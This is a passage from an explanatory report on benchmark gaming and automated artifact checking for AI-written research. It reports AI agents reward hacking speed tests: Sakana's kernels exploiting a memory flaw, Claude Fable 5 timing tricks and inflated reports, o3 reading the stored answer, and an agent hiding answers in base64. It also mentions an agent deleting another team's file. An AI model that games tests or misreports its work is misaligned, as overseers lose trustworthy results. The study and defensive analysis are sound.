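Speed records should suit an artifact standard much better than the open-ended questions in the previous section, because deciding which of two programs is faster takes no expert judgment. Anyone with similar hardware can repeat the test by running both programs on the same computer and timing them. But in two prominent cases, agents delivered code that scored well partly because it exploited weaknesses in the test.

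### Sakana's claim of GPU programs up to 381 times faster

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. Most machine-learning researchers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a standard software library. Faster kernels would make AI models cheaper to run, but few people have the skill to write them.

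*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested its system on KernelBench, a public set of 250 operations written in PyTorch. Language models first translated each operation into a CUDA kernel. A test program ran the kernel and the PyTorch original on the same inputs, compared their outputs, and timed the kernel if the outputs matched. The system then showed the language models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. After several rounds, it kept the fastest. Each kernel cost about $15 and took less than two hours.

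By this test, the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 operations. The median speedup on those 186 was 1.52, meaning that PyTorch took 1.52 times as long. On their results page, Lange and colleagues listed speedups of 381 and 147 for two operations. They also released about 30,000 kernels with their timings, including 17,481 that had passed the test, and suggested that others train language models on them.

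### How outsiders found the flaw

Sakana had done roughly what an artifact standard would require, and within about a day people on X had run the code and found something wrong. One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the code and pointed out that two of Sakana's benchmark runs gave conflicting results.

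The mistake let some kernels pass without a real check of their output. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Stanford group that makes the benchmark, describes a common flaw of this type. The test program computes the right answer with PyTorch and leaves it in memory. If it then reads the kernel's answer from the same place, a kernel that does nothing will appear to be correct and extremely fast.

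Sakana soon confirmed the problem. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". Sakana said the system had also found other ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, said it had made the test program more robust, and promised a revised paper. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that the real improvement would be closer to 10 to 100 percent, according to Techmeme's summary of the interview, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

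A reviewer who had followed Sakana's instructions would probably have reproduced the false speedups, because the flaw was in the test that came with the artifact. The outsiders found it by reading the code and timing the kernels in their own way. In the original report, Lange and colleagues say they had tried to guard against such problems by checking their top kernels on a range of inputs and looking for code that exploited the test. They also knew that METR, which evaluates AI models, had removed flawed tasks from KernelBench, but they kept the full set so that others could compare results.

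### What remained after the correction

Sakana later replaced the claims on its announcement page with the abstract of a new paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. In it, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49x. Some of the exploits had produced false speedups of 50x to 120x.

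A few such results can distort an average. If 197 kernels have a true speedup of 1.49 and three have a false speedup of 100, the average of all 200 is almost 3. The median would hardly change, which is why the original report's median of 1.52 looked believable next to the 381.

Some of the excluded speedups came from kernels that gave correct answers. One operation that METR had flagged turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, then averages the shares. For a list of n numbers the result is always 1/n, so a kernel can skip the calculation and still be right for every input, but this speedup has no practical use. The Stanford group kept some of the tasks that METR had removed, arguing that real models also contain redundant operations. Whether a shortcut counts as a real improvement can therefore depend on what the test is meant to represent.

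The new paper also introduced a stricter test, robust-kbench, which runs each kernel on several kinds of input and times it in more than one way. The system still made some operations up to 2.5 times faster.

Correcting the paper did not remove the flawed kernels from Sakana's released archive. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (March 2026) compared a newer system with Sakana's. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and reviewed its code for signs of gaming. If they found any, they moved on to the next fastest. Anyone who trusted the archive's labels would have risked comparing their system with kernels that did no work.

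Leaving such kernels in public could also teach other agents to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, and 34 percent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. These agents worked together on shared problems, so the rates may be lower for agents that find old code in an archive. Still, the experiments suggest that archives should separate known cheats from other code instead of only labelling them.

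Publicity did a lot to speed up the discovery. A well-funded company had claimed a hundredfold speedup, and many experts wanted to know how the company had achieved it. Far fewer people would volunteer to check an agent-written paper that claims a 20 percent speedup, and an equally serious flaw in its test could go unnoticed for years.

### Claude Fable 5 and the CIFAR-10 record

Researchers could separate real from false gains in more detail in a 2026 experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because they audited the agent's work themselves. The agent had to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) set an early record, which Jordan later improved to 2.59 seconds. The company Hiverge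 then reduced it to 1.98 seconds.

Fable started from Hiverge's code and had five attempts. In each, it could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) but not the internet. A scoring program trained each submission between 4 and 16 times and reported the average time. By the end, Fable had achieved a 22 percent improvement according to this program.

The researchers then removed the changes that they considered gaming from Fable's best solution and ran it 200 times. It averaged 1.828 seconds, against 1.978 for Hiverge's code, a 7.6 percent improvement and a new record. Training times vary from run to run, but the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an average of 200 runs is about seven times as precise as an average of four.

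Most of the real gain came from starting training on smaller images. Fable shrank the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, which leaves 56 percent of the pixels, then moved to 28 by 28 and finally to full size. The classifier needed slightly more training to reach 94 percent accuracy, but the early steps were so much faster that the total time fell. Researchers had long used this technique on larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 records. Fable found it in four of its five attempts.

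The remaining gains depended on what the clock measured:

| How the researchers timed the code | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Hiverge's record | 1.978 |
| Fable's best solution, with preparation included | 1.828 |
| The same solution, with preparation left out | 1.766 |
| The same, counting only fast machines | 1.726 |

Fable had moved some of the work into a preparation step that the scoring program didn't time. It also resubmitted its code in the hope of landing on a slightly faster rented machine, and called these resubmissions "lottery tickets". It had the GPU pause for a minute before timing began so that it would run cooler and slightly faster, which saved about 9 milliseconds. In the last row, Fable's code appears to be 0.252 seconds faster than Hiverge's, but 0.102 seconds of that, or 40 percent, came from the way the researchers measured it.

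It is debatable whether all of this was cheating. Fable seems to have regarded the untimed preparation as fair, and listed it among its main techniques. But it used the word "genuine" only for changes to the training method or the program, which suggests that it saw the pause and the resubmissions differently. The instructions to keep improving its score until it ran out of time or tokens may also have encouraged these tricks, which Fable often turned to after it had declared the legitimate work finished.

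Fable's reports were also unreliable. In one attempt, it made no real progress and got its best time by resubmitting many times. In its final report, it nevertheless took credit for techniques already in Hiverge's code and described an improvement from a 12-second baseline that appears nowhere else in the record. Comparing the final program with the starting code would have shown how little Fable had contributed.

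Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, couldn't beat Hiverge's code, so the researchers had them start from Jordan's. Both appeared to improve it by about 23 percent. Most of the gain came from shortening the training, which the researchers had lengthened so that the starting code would reliably reach 94 percent. These changes were legitimate, but the percentage overstated the models' improvement because the starting code was slower than it needed to be.

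### Why searching against a fixed test rewards its flaws

Every test has flaws that sometimes give a bad program a high score. These flaws do little harm when someone writes one program and tests it once, because that program is unlikely to benefit from them. An agent that writes many programs and keeps the highest-scoring one is much more likely to end up exploiting a flaw.

Suppose each kernel has a 0.1 percent chance of exploiting a flaw in the test and appearing 100 times faster than the original, while no legitimate kernel is more than twice as fast. If an agent tries n kernels and keeps the fastest, the chance that the winner exploits a flaw is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Sakana's archive contains about 122 kernels per task, which would give a chance of 11 percent. With 1,000 kernels per task, the chance would be 63 percent, even if the agent never intended to cheat.

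The problem is worse with real agents because they don't try programs at random. The AI CUDA Engineer used its fastest apparently correct kernels as examples for the next round, so later kernels could copy one that exploited the test. Training can have a similar effect. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, so the model will learn unintended ways to score well unless developers design training tasks carefully.

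An agent may also look for the flaw deliberately. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast kernel, found and returned the answer the scoring program had already calculated, and how it interfered with the timing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that this behaviour has become more elaborate and often looks premeditated.

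### Hidden tests, fresh inputs and independent timing

Held-out tests, which also guard against selection on test scores, catch a kernel that works only on the practice inputs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses them to measure gaming in kernels and other algorithms. Agents improve their code against a visible score that takes little compute, and the researchers evaluate the code on separate tasks that the agents can't access. If the visible score rises while the hidden one stays flat or falls, the agent has only learned to satisfy the visible test.

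A hidden test loses its value if the agent can submit to it hundreds of times and see each score, or if the agent can access the test itself. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model in Epoch AI's experiment, sometimes used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests. Running the test only once, on a separate computer, would make both problems much less likely.

Fresh inputs make it harder for a program to pass by returning stored answers or relying on quirks of the data. The Stanford group's update can draw test numbers from several different distributions, including ones with many extreme values, and robust-kbench also changes the size of the inputs. A kernel that returns a stored answer would fail such a test, as would one that works only when all numbers are close to zero. But even with fresh inputs, a program can compute every answer correctly and still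 do part of its work before the timing starts, as Fable's did.

To support a claim about speed, the timing has to be independent of the program being timed. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers included preparation in everyone's time, specified the type of machine and averaged over many such machines. The task also has to be large enough to time meaningfully. Some of the original KernelBench operations finished in a few millionths of a second, so the measured time mostly reflected the delay in starting a kernel. The Stanford group enlarged these operations until most of the time went into the calculation. One simple operation now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

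Readers can detect some false claims without running any code. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision the Stanford group considered, so the multiplication must take at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but the chip can do that while it computes. Any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds has skipped some of the work. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, a kernel that does all the work can be at most about 1.4 times as fast.

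This check can't catch cheating when the claimed speedup is modest. The Stanford group says that after it fixes known exploits, models keep finding new ones that are often harder to detect, and it recommends that people inspect any code with a high score. A conference could limit this work by inspecting only the winning program for each claim, then the runner-up if the winner is rejected.

### How often current agents cheat

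In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a number. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibits, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

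| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, though they come from the same attempts. METR considers none of them a robust measure of what Sol can do. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

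METR's estimates show how much cheating can distort a measurement, but not how often agents cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them.

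The tracker's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting speed tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was using in order to free up storage space. A research agent might never face that situation but might face others that the scenarios don't cover. The average also doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, which would seriously understate the problem for a research group whose task resembled that one scenario.

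In a separate set of evaluations, UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, used an AI monitor to check each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when an agent makes many attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of attempts at a research problem, it would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent attempts. If it did, a group that published only the highest score would quite likely publish one obtained by cheating.

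## AI agents that check artifacts and write reproduction scripts

Reading the code can reveal that an agent cheated to get its score, but artifact reviewers don't have time to read all the code agents write. Several research groups have therefore built agents to do the checking. Many of these return only a verdict or a list of numbers, so a reader who doubts the original agent's claim has to trust the checking agent. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes Artisan, an agent that instead returns a reproduction script other people can read and run.

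### How Artisan produces a script

Artisan starts with a paper, one of its tables and the web address of its artifact. Before the agent begins, a program replaces the table's digits with question marks. For example, in one test paper's table, which lists two counts for each software project, the row "PoolTogether 15 1" becomes "PoolTogether ?? ?". The agent can see which numbers it has to produce and how many digits they have, but not their values.

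Baek and Pradel hide the digits because, during development, an agent that could see them tried to cheat by using them. It had been told not to put the table's text in its script, so it converted the table to base64, which represents data as text, and planned to have the script decode it when it ran. The output would have matched the paper exactly without any experiment being run.

The agent sees question marks in place of the digits in the paper's tables. It downloads the artifact, reads the instructions, runs the experiments and writes a script that should repeat the whole process from scratch. Program output is rarely formatted like a table in a paper, so a separate language model picks out the relevant numbers and fills in the question marks.

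When the agent submits its script, a component called the output judge runs it in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from the agent's work. The judge then compares the results with the hidden table. If the script crashes, the agent gets the error message and can try again. If only some numbers are wrong, the agent learns which ones are right. In one example, a script correctly produced one count, 7,799,929, but gave 168,482 for another instead of 260,249. The feedback confirmed the first count and showed question marks for the second.

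Once all the numbers match, the method judge, a language model, reads the script to see how it obtained them. If the script copied its results, the agent has to find another way to produce them.

### Copying, recomputing and rerunning

A script can regenerate a table in three ways. For method A, the image classifier from the first section, it could print an accuracy figure stored in the artifact, recompute the accuracy from saved predictions, or train the classifier again. Baek and Pradel call these copied results, last-mile reproduction and full reproduction:

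| Kind of script | Example | What a match shows | Artisan's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied results | Copies a summary file that came with the artifact | The file agrees with the paper | Rejects it |
| Last-mile reproduction | Recomputes a table from stored raw data, because generating the data takes hundreds of hours | The last step of the analysis gives the published numbers | Accepts it |
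| Full reproduction | Generates the data for one example and then analyses them | The experiment itself gives the published numbers | Accepts it |

Accepting last-mile scripts is a practical compromise. Even the scripts Baek wrote by hand to prove that each table was reproducible were last-mile for half of the tables. But a last-mile script would still regenerate the published table if a research agent had invented its raw data.

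Baek and Pradel examined 30 scripts in which agents copied results. Twelve used result files in the artifact, seven used text extracted from the paper's PDF, and seven used output saved in the authors' notebooks. In three cases the agent worked out the hidden numbers from the surrounding text, and in one it found a copy of the paper online.

A conference could prevent some of this without a language model by deleting the stored results and running each script with no internet connection and no copy of the paper. That wouldn't catch a script with the numbers typed in, but changing the input data might. If a script prints the same accuracy after someone removes half of the test images, it probably isn't computing it.

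### Artisan's results on 60 preselected tables

Artisan, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, reproduced 44 of 60 tables, 24 fully and 20 by the last step. Each table took an average of 48 minutes and cost an average of $0.45 in language-model fees. The best general-purpose coding agent reproduced 14 tables with the same model. That agent had neither the table with hidden digits nor the judges' feedback, so the comparison mainly shows how much those additions help.

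The 60 tables were unusually easy to reproduce. Baek and Pradel began with 114 software-engineering papers from 2024 whose artifacts reviewers had judged reusable. They dropped 42 that didn't use Docker, nine that relied on non-public online services, 19 that needed GPUs or other special hardware, and 12 that reported running times above eight hours. Baek then tried the remaining 32 by hand and dropped nine more because he couldn't reproduce any of their tables within eight hours. That left 23 papers, a fifth of the original set. Artisan's 73 percent is therefore a share of the tables that a skilled person had already reproduced at least in part.

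The hardware rule alone would exclude much of the machine-learning research that agents produce. Artisan also requires an exact match, which rules out most experiments that involve random variation, including the usual training of method A. Baek and Pradel point out that Artisan couldn't reproduce its own evaluation, because a language model's output varies from run to run.

Even in this favourable sample, Baek and Pradel found 20 previously unknown discrepancies between papers and their artifacts, in 13 of the 23 papers. Nine arose because the public artifact differed from the one used for the paper, five were copying mistakes, such as 1.15 in place of 0.15, four were rounding errors, and two were errors in the artifact itself. Baek and Pradel reported all but the rounding errors, and the papers' authors confirmed 14 of those 16. Six of the 20 discrepancies were in papers that Pradel himself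 had co-written.

A person had to decide in each case whether the paper, the artifact or the new script was wrong. Artisan can't do this because its output judge treats the expected table as correct. In one paper, the published p-values were corrected for multiple tests, but the artifact's code saved the uncorrected ones. After the output judge rejected its script, the agent noticed this and rightly added the correction. But the same feedback could lead an agent to try one analysis after another until it reached a published number that was wrong. Baek and Pradel replaced erroneous tables with corrected ones for their test, but a conference checking a new paper wouldn't have a corrected table.

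### How reliable the method judge is

Baek and Pradel tested the method judge, which used the smaller model GPT-5-mini, on the 30 copying scripts and the 60 scripts written by hand:

| Actual method | Judged full | Judged last-mile | Judged copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reproduction | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Last-mile reproduction | 11 | 18 | 1 |
| Copied results | 0 | 3 | 27 |

It classified 73 of the 90 correctly, or 81 percent. It did better at deciding whether to accept or reject a script, with 85 of 90 correct. Most of its mistakes were labelling last-mile scripts as full reproductions. Readers who relied on the labels would often believe that someone had rerun an experiment when only the final analysis had run.

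The judge makes a large difference despite these errors. Without it, 21 of Artisan's 60 scripts copied their results, up from two, and full reproductions fell from 24 to nine. Evidently, when the judge rejected a shortcut, the agent often ran the experiment instead.

One of the judge's false alarms involved a script that ran a statistics program and then copied the results file the program had written. The judge can read scripts but not run them, so it assumed that the file had come with the artifact. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) finds more generally that language models judge less well when they lack relevant material. In one example, a judge flagged a faulty answer only after the researchers also showed it the source passages. Giving the method judge a list of the files that existed before the run would probably prevent such mistakes.

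### ArtifactCopilot's rubric for awarding badges

Artisan checks one table at a time, but artifact reviewers also have to judge whether the instructions are usable, whether the program runs and which claims its output supports. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an agent, ArtifactCopilot, to recommend the ACM's Available, Functional and Reusable badges. They first wrote a detailed rubric, because the ACM's definitions don't specify how much of an artifact must run or how much repair is acceptable.

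The rubric records how much the reviewer had to intervene and how much evidence the run produced:

| Level | Intervention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Followed the instructions as written | Nothing executable |
| 1 | Installed packages or chose compatible versions | Only stored or precomputed material |
| 2 | Fixed paths, commands or the order of steps | Valid output from a representative part of the work |
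| 3 | Changed settings or secondary scripts without changing the experiment | Results in the paper's form from all or nearly all of the main experiment |
| 4 | Changed the algorithm, model, metric, experiment or core data processing | |

To earn the Functional badge, an artifact needs evidence at level 2 or above and no intervention at level 4. It must also score at least a "weak accept" for its setup, its execution and the link between its output and the paper. An artifact can still pass if the reviewer has to install a missing package, but it fails if the reviewer has to rewrite the code that computes accuracy. It fails even if the new accuracy matches the paper's, because the reviewer has tested a different experiment.

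ArtifactCopilot works through the rubric in a fixed order and logs each intervention as it happens, so it can't understate a repair after the repair works. Before it moves to the next stage, a separate check compares its conclusions with the logs.

To test ArtifactCopilot, two of the researchers independently judged 60 artifacts with the finished rubric, and a third helped settle their disagreements. ArtifactCopilot's badges matched the settled ones 70.56 percent of the time, averaged over three runs. Most of its errors were badges lower than the artifact deserved. When it rated an artifact at least Functional, it was right 98.6 percent of the time, but it missed 29 percent of the artifacts that deserved that rating and about half of those that deserved the Reusable badge.

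Much of the benefit comes from the rubric. The coding agent Codex, running on the same language model as ArtifactCopilot, agreed with the researchers 39 percent of the time with only the ACM's badge policy and 56 percent of the time with the rubric. Adding ArtifactCopilot's instructions for each stage raised agreement to 68 percent.

### Do human reviewers agree any better?

While Wu and colleagues were still drafting the rubric, two of them reviewed 24 other artifacts and awarded the same badge in only 54.2 percent of cases. They disagreed partly because the draft was unclear on several points, such as whether running a representative part of the experiment was enough for the Functional badge. Because of this ambiguity and the different samples, ArtifactCopilot's higher figure of 70.56 percent is not good evidence that it is more consistent than people.

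The two reviewers' initial judgments of the 60 test artifacts, made with the final rubric, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both reviewers awarded the four possible outcomes in roughly the final proportions, they would agree by chance on about 29 percent of the artifacts, so a kappa of 0.85 means they agreed on about 0.29 + 0.85 × 0.71, or 89 percent. The reviewers therefore seem to have agreed with each other clearly more often than ArtifactCopilot agreed with their final verdicts.

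ArtifactCopilot's badges also vary from run to run. Only 32 of the 60 artifacts got the same badge in all three runs, so a conference that ran it once would make some decisions partly by luck. Running it several times would reveal the unstable cases, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. In *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation*, Amougou Mbida and Angermeir (2026) ran a similar checker ten times on each of five artifacts. Its verdicts were 91.4 percent consistent from run to run but agreed with the researchers' own only 75.4 percent of the time. The researchers compare the checker to a linter, a program that points out likely mistakes in code, and don't treat its approval as proof that results are reproducible.

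Wu and colleagues would likewise leave the badge decision to people and use the agent to gather evidence. In a small study, eight researchers reviewed artifacts with and without ArtifactCopilot's reports. They felt somewhat more confident with a report, and their decision agreed with it in 15 of 16 reviews. The reports may have been right, but some reviewers may just have deferred to them. A conference could make deference less likely by showing reviewers the logs and output first, and the recommended badge only after they have decided.

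### A pipeline for security artifacts

An accuracy figure can make a checker look useful when it adds little. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline on the security papers whose code Olszewski and colleagues had spent eight person-years trying to run. A small language model reads the paper and its instructions and estimates whether the code will run. If the estimate is favourable, an agent tries to install and run the code in a container.

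The pipeline correctly judged whether the artifact would run for 72 percent of 126 papers. Always answering "won't run" would have been slightly more accurate, because 73.8 percent of the artifacts had not run when people followed the authors' instructions. Of the 33 artifacts that had run for people, the pipeline got nine running. It also reported success on 11 of the 93 that had not, though the agent may have repaired some of those.

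The screening stage is meant to save computing time by discarding hopeless cases, but it discarded only six of 130 papers, and three of those had code that ran. The installation agent used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and newer agents do much better, so these figures are weak evidence of what is possible now.

During development, the agent once couldn't get a program to run, so it proposed turning the whole program into comments, which a computer ignores. The program would then have finished without an error but done nothing. Heye and colleagues changed the agent's instructions to prevent this. Under Wu and colleagues' rubric, such an edit would count as a level 4 intervention and the empty output as no evidence, so the artifact would fail.

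### Preparing artifacts so that the next rerun is easier

If an agent spends hours repairing an artifact and then reports only a verdict, the next person has to repair it again. The *ReproBridge* system saves the repairs. Its agents work through a paper and its code and produce a corrected program, a tested installation procedure, a launch script for each experiment and a guide that explains every choice. Another agent can then rerun the experiments without seeing how the first one solved the problems.

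In one of the papers, the released code labelled all 10,000 validation images as the same class. An agent using that code measured a loss, or prediction error, of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. ReproBridge added a script that sorted the images correctly, and a new agent using the prepared artifact got 2.288.

The team tested the system on 1,029 results from 36 papers published at ICML 2026. Five people had independently rerun the experiment behind each result, and a new rerun passed if it fell within a set margin of their average. The margin was the larger of 1 percent of the average and 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5), where s is the standard deviation of the five measurements. If five reruns of method A averaged 94 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of half a point, the margin would be about 1.5 points. Scores of 92 and 96 would both fail, because the test measures only agreement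 with the earlier reruns.

Four agents tried to reproduce the results from either the released code or the prepared artifacts. The prepared artifacts raised their average success rate from 76.4 to 92.6 percent. The weakest agent gained 23.2 points and the strongest 5.5. In a smaller test on 287 results, the success rate was 73.9 percent with the released code, 81.2 percent with the working files left over from an earlier attempt, and 93.0 percent with the full prepared artifact.

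The prepared artifacts also reduced cheating. An auditing agent checked the results that matched for copied values, substituted measurements and similar shortcuts. It flagged 330 when the agents worked from the released code and 39 when they used the prepared artifacts. Agents apparently take fewer shortcuts when it is easier to reproduce results honestly.

As with Artisan, the selection of tasks favoured success. The 36 papers contained 1,463 eligible results, and the test excluded the 30 percent for which people could not run the experiment or got measurements that disagreed with the paper. Across the four agents, preparation turned 813 failures into successes but also turned 136 successes into failures, 50 of them on a single paper. If the preparing agent chooses a wrong setting, every later agent may inherit it, and their agreement will then look like independent confirmation.

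### What automated checking costs

These are the average language-model fees for each kind of check:

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| ArtifactCopilot recommends badges for one artifact | $0.125 |
| Artisan writes a script for one table | $0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 reruns one machine-learning paper from its released code | $48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 reruns the same paper from a prepared artifact | $37 |
| ReproBridge prepares one paper's artifact | $140 |

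The first two costs are tiny compared with the cost of the 13 hours SC's reviewers spent on an artifact. At those rates, badge recommendations for 1,000 papers would cost $125. The ReproBridge experiments cost more, partly because the work takes much longer. Their figures also exclude GPU time, and each session could use eight GPUs for up to 24 hours.

Preparing an artifact saves money only if people reuse it often. With Sonnet 5, the savings would cover the preparation cost after 13 reruns of the whole set of papers, and with the other two Claude models after eight or nine. Few agent-written papers will be rerun that many times. The stronger reason to spend $140 on preparation is that it makes the rerun more likely to succeed. A research agent could do most of this preparation itself while it still has its files and a working installation.

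None of the prices includes the cost of having a person investigate a mismatch. If Artisan's sample is representative, more than half of papers will have at least one mismatch, even among those whose artifacts already earned a badge.

### When the checker shares the author's blind spots

A research agent and its checker may use the same language model, or models trained on much the same text, so they may share blind spots. The checker can still detect that a script crashes on a clean machine or prints 0.15 where the paper has 1.15. Shared blind spots matter when it has to judge whether a shortcut is acceptable or whether an output supports a claim.

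The ReproBridge experiments suggest how large the problem can be. Codex and Claude Opus 5 both audited the same matching results, which four agents had obtained from the released code:

| Agent that reran the experiments | Matching results | Flagged by Codex | Flagged by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
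| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |

Opus 5 flagged about two thirds as many of Gemini's results as Codex did, but none of its own. The human check mentioned earlier confirmed 31 of 35 Codex flags. If that rate also held for the 43 Opus 5 results that Codex flagged, about 38 were real violations that Opus 5 missed in its own work. Opus 5 was much stricter with Sonnet 4.6, an older model from the same company, so shared ancestry doesn't fully explain the difference. Newer models may also take shortcuts that are harder to see.

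A fresh copy of the same model can catch careless mistakes. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), an AI analyst concluded that a control group was clean after reading only part of the data. A separate session of a model from the same family read all of it and showed the conclusion was false. But the researchers worried that both models might overlook the same kinds of violation, so they had a model from another company repeat two of the main analyses.

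Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In general, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Here ρ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges.

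It is unclear how much it helps to choose models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the same company or family, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Both studies mostly concern judging answers, and auditing a record of what an agent ran may be different.

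The choice of auditor model may hardly matter for catching blatant gaming. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave auditor models from three companies five runs in which agents were known to have gamed the test, and every auditor caught all five. The auditors also cleared all 40 ordinary runs they examined. Their agreement on the ordinary runs is weaker evidence, because they could all have missed the same subtle problem, though the researchers read a sample of the audit reports and found no mistakes.

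A checker is more independent if it has information that the agent it checks did not have. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) gives its evaluating agent the steps a human expert wrote for reproducing each claim. The evaluator can detect that an agent skipped a step, even if the evaluator's own model would have skipped it too.

The checker can also obtain the result in a different way. In *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials research, an auditor recalculates important conclusions when necessary, using a different physical model of the forces between atoms. The equivalent for method A would be to train the classifier with another software library. If a bug in the original library had produced the two-point lead, the lead would probably disappear, even if both agents had trusted that library.

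## Replacing the paper with a research package and testable claims

The checking agents in the previous section often had to work out details missing from a paper or its code. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (April 2026), Liu, Pei and colleagues propose that researchers publish a structured folder of files, called an Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), instead of a paper. An agent would then generate a paper from the folder for people to read. ARATest, a program from October 2026, turns claims in these folders into tests that a computer can run.

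### How much published papers omit

To measure the omissions, Liu and colleagues used PaperBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. For 23 papers, experts had listed everything a faithful replication must include, which came to 8,921 requirements. One says that training must use batches of 64 examples, for instance, and another that results must be averages over five random seeds. An AI judge compared each requirement with the text of the paper:

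| Requirements about | Number | Fully specified | Partly specified | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3,942 | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Running the experiments | 4,355 | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Analysing the results | 624 | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

Missing hyperparameters were the most common gap, followed by vague descriptions. Only 5.4 percent of the requirements for obtaining data were fully specified, the lowest share for any type of requirement.

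The judge looked only at the papers, not at the code that accompanied 15 of the 23, so a determined reader could fill some of the gaps from the code. The requirements also overlap heavily. One paper accounts for nearly 1,300 of them because its experiments trained the same models under a large grid of settings. But the median paper fully specified 45.3 percent of its requirements, so a few bad papers don't explain the result.

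### The four parts of the package

An ARA has four main folders. For method A, the image classifier from the first section, they might contain:

| Folder | Contents | Example for method A |
|---|---|---|
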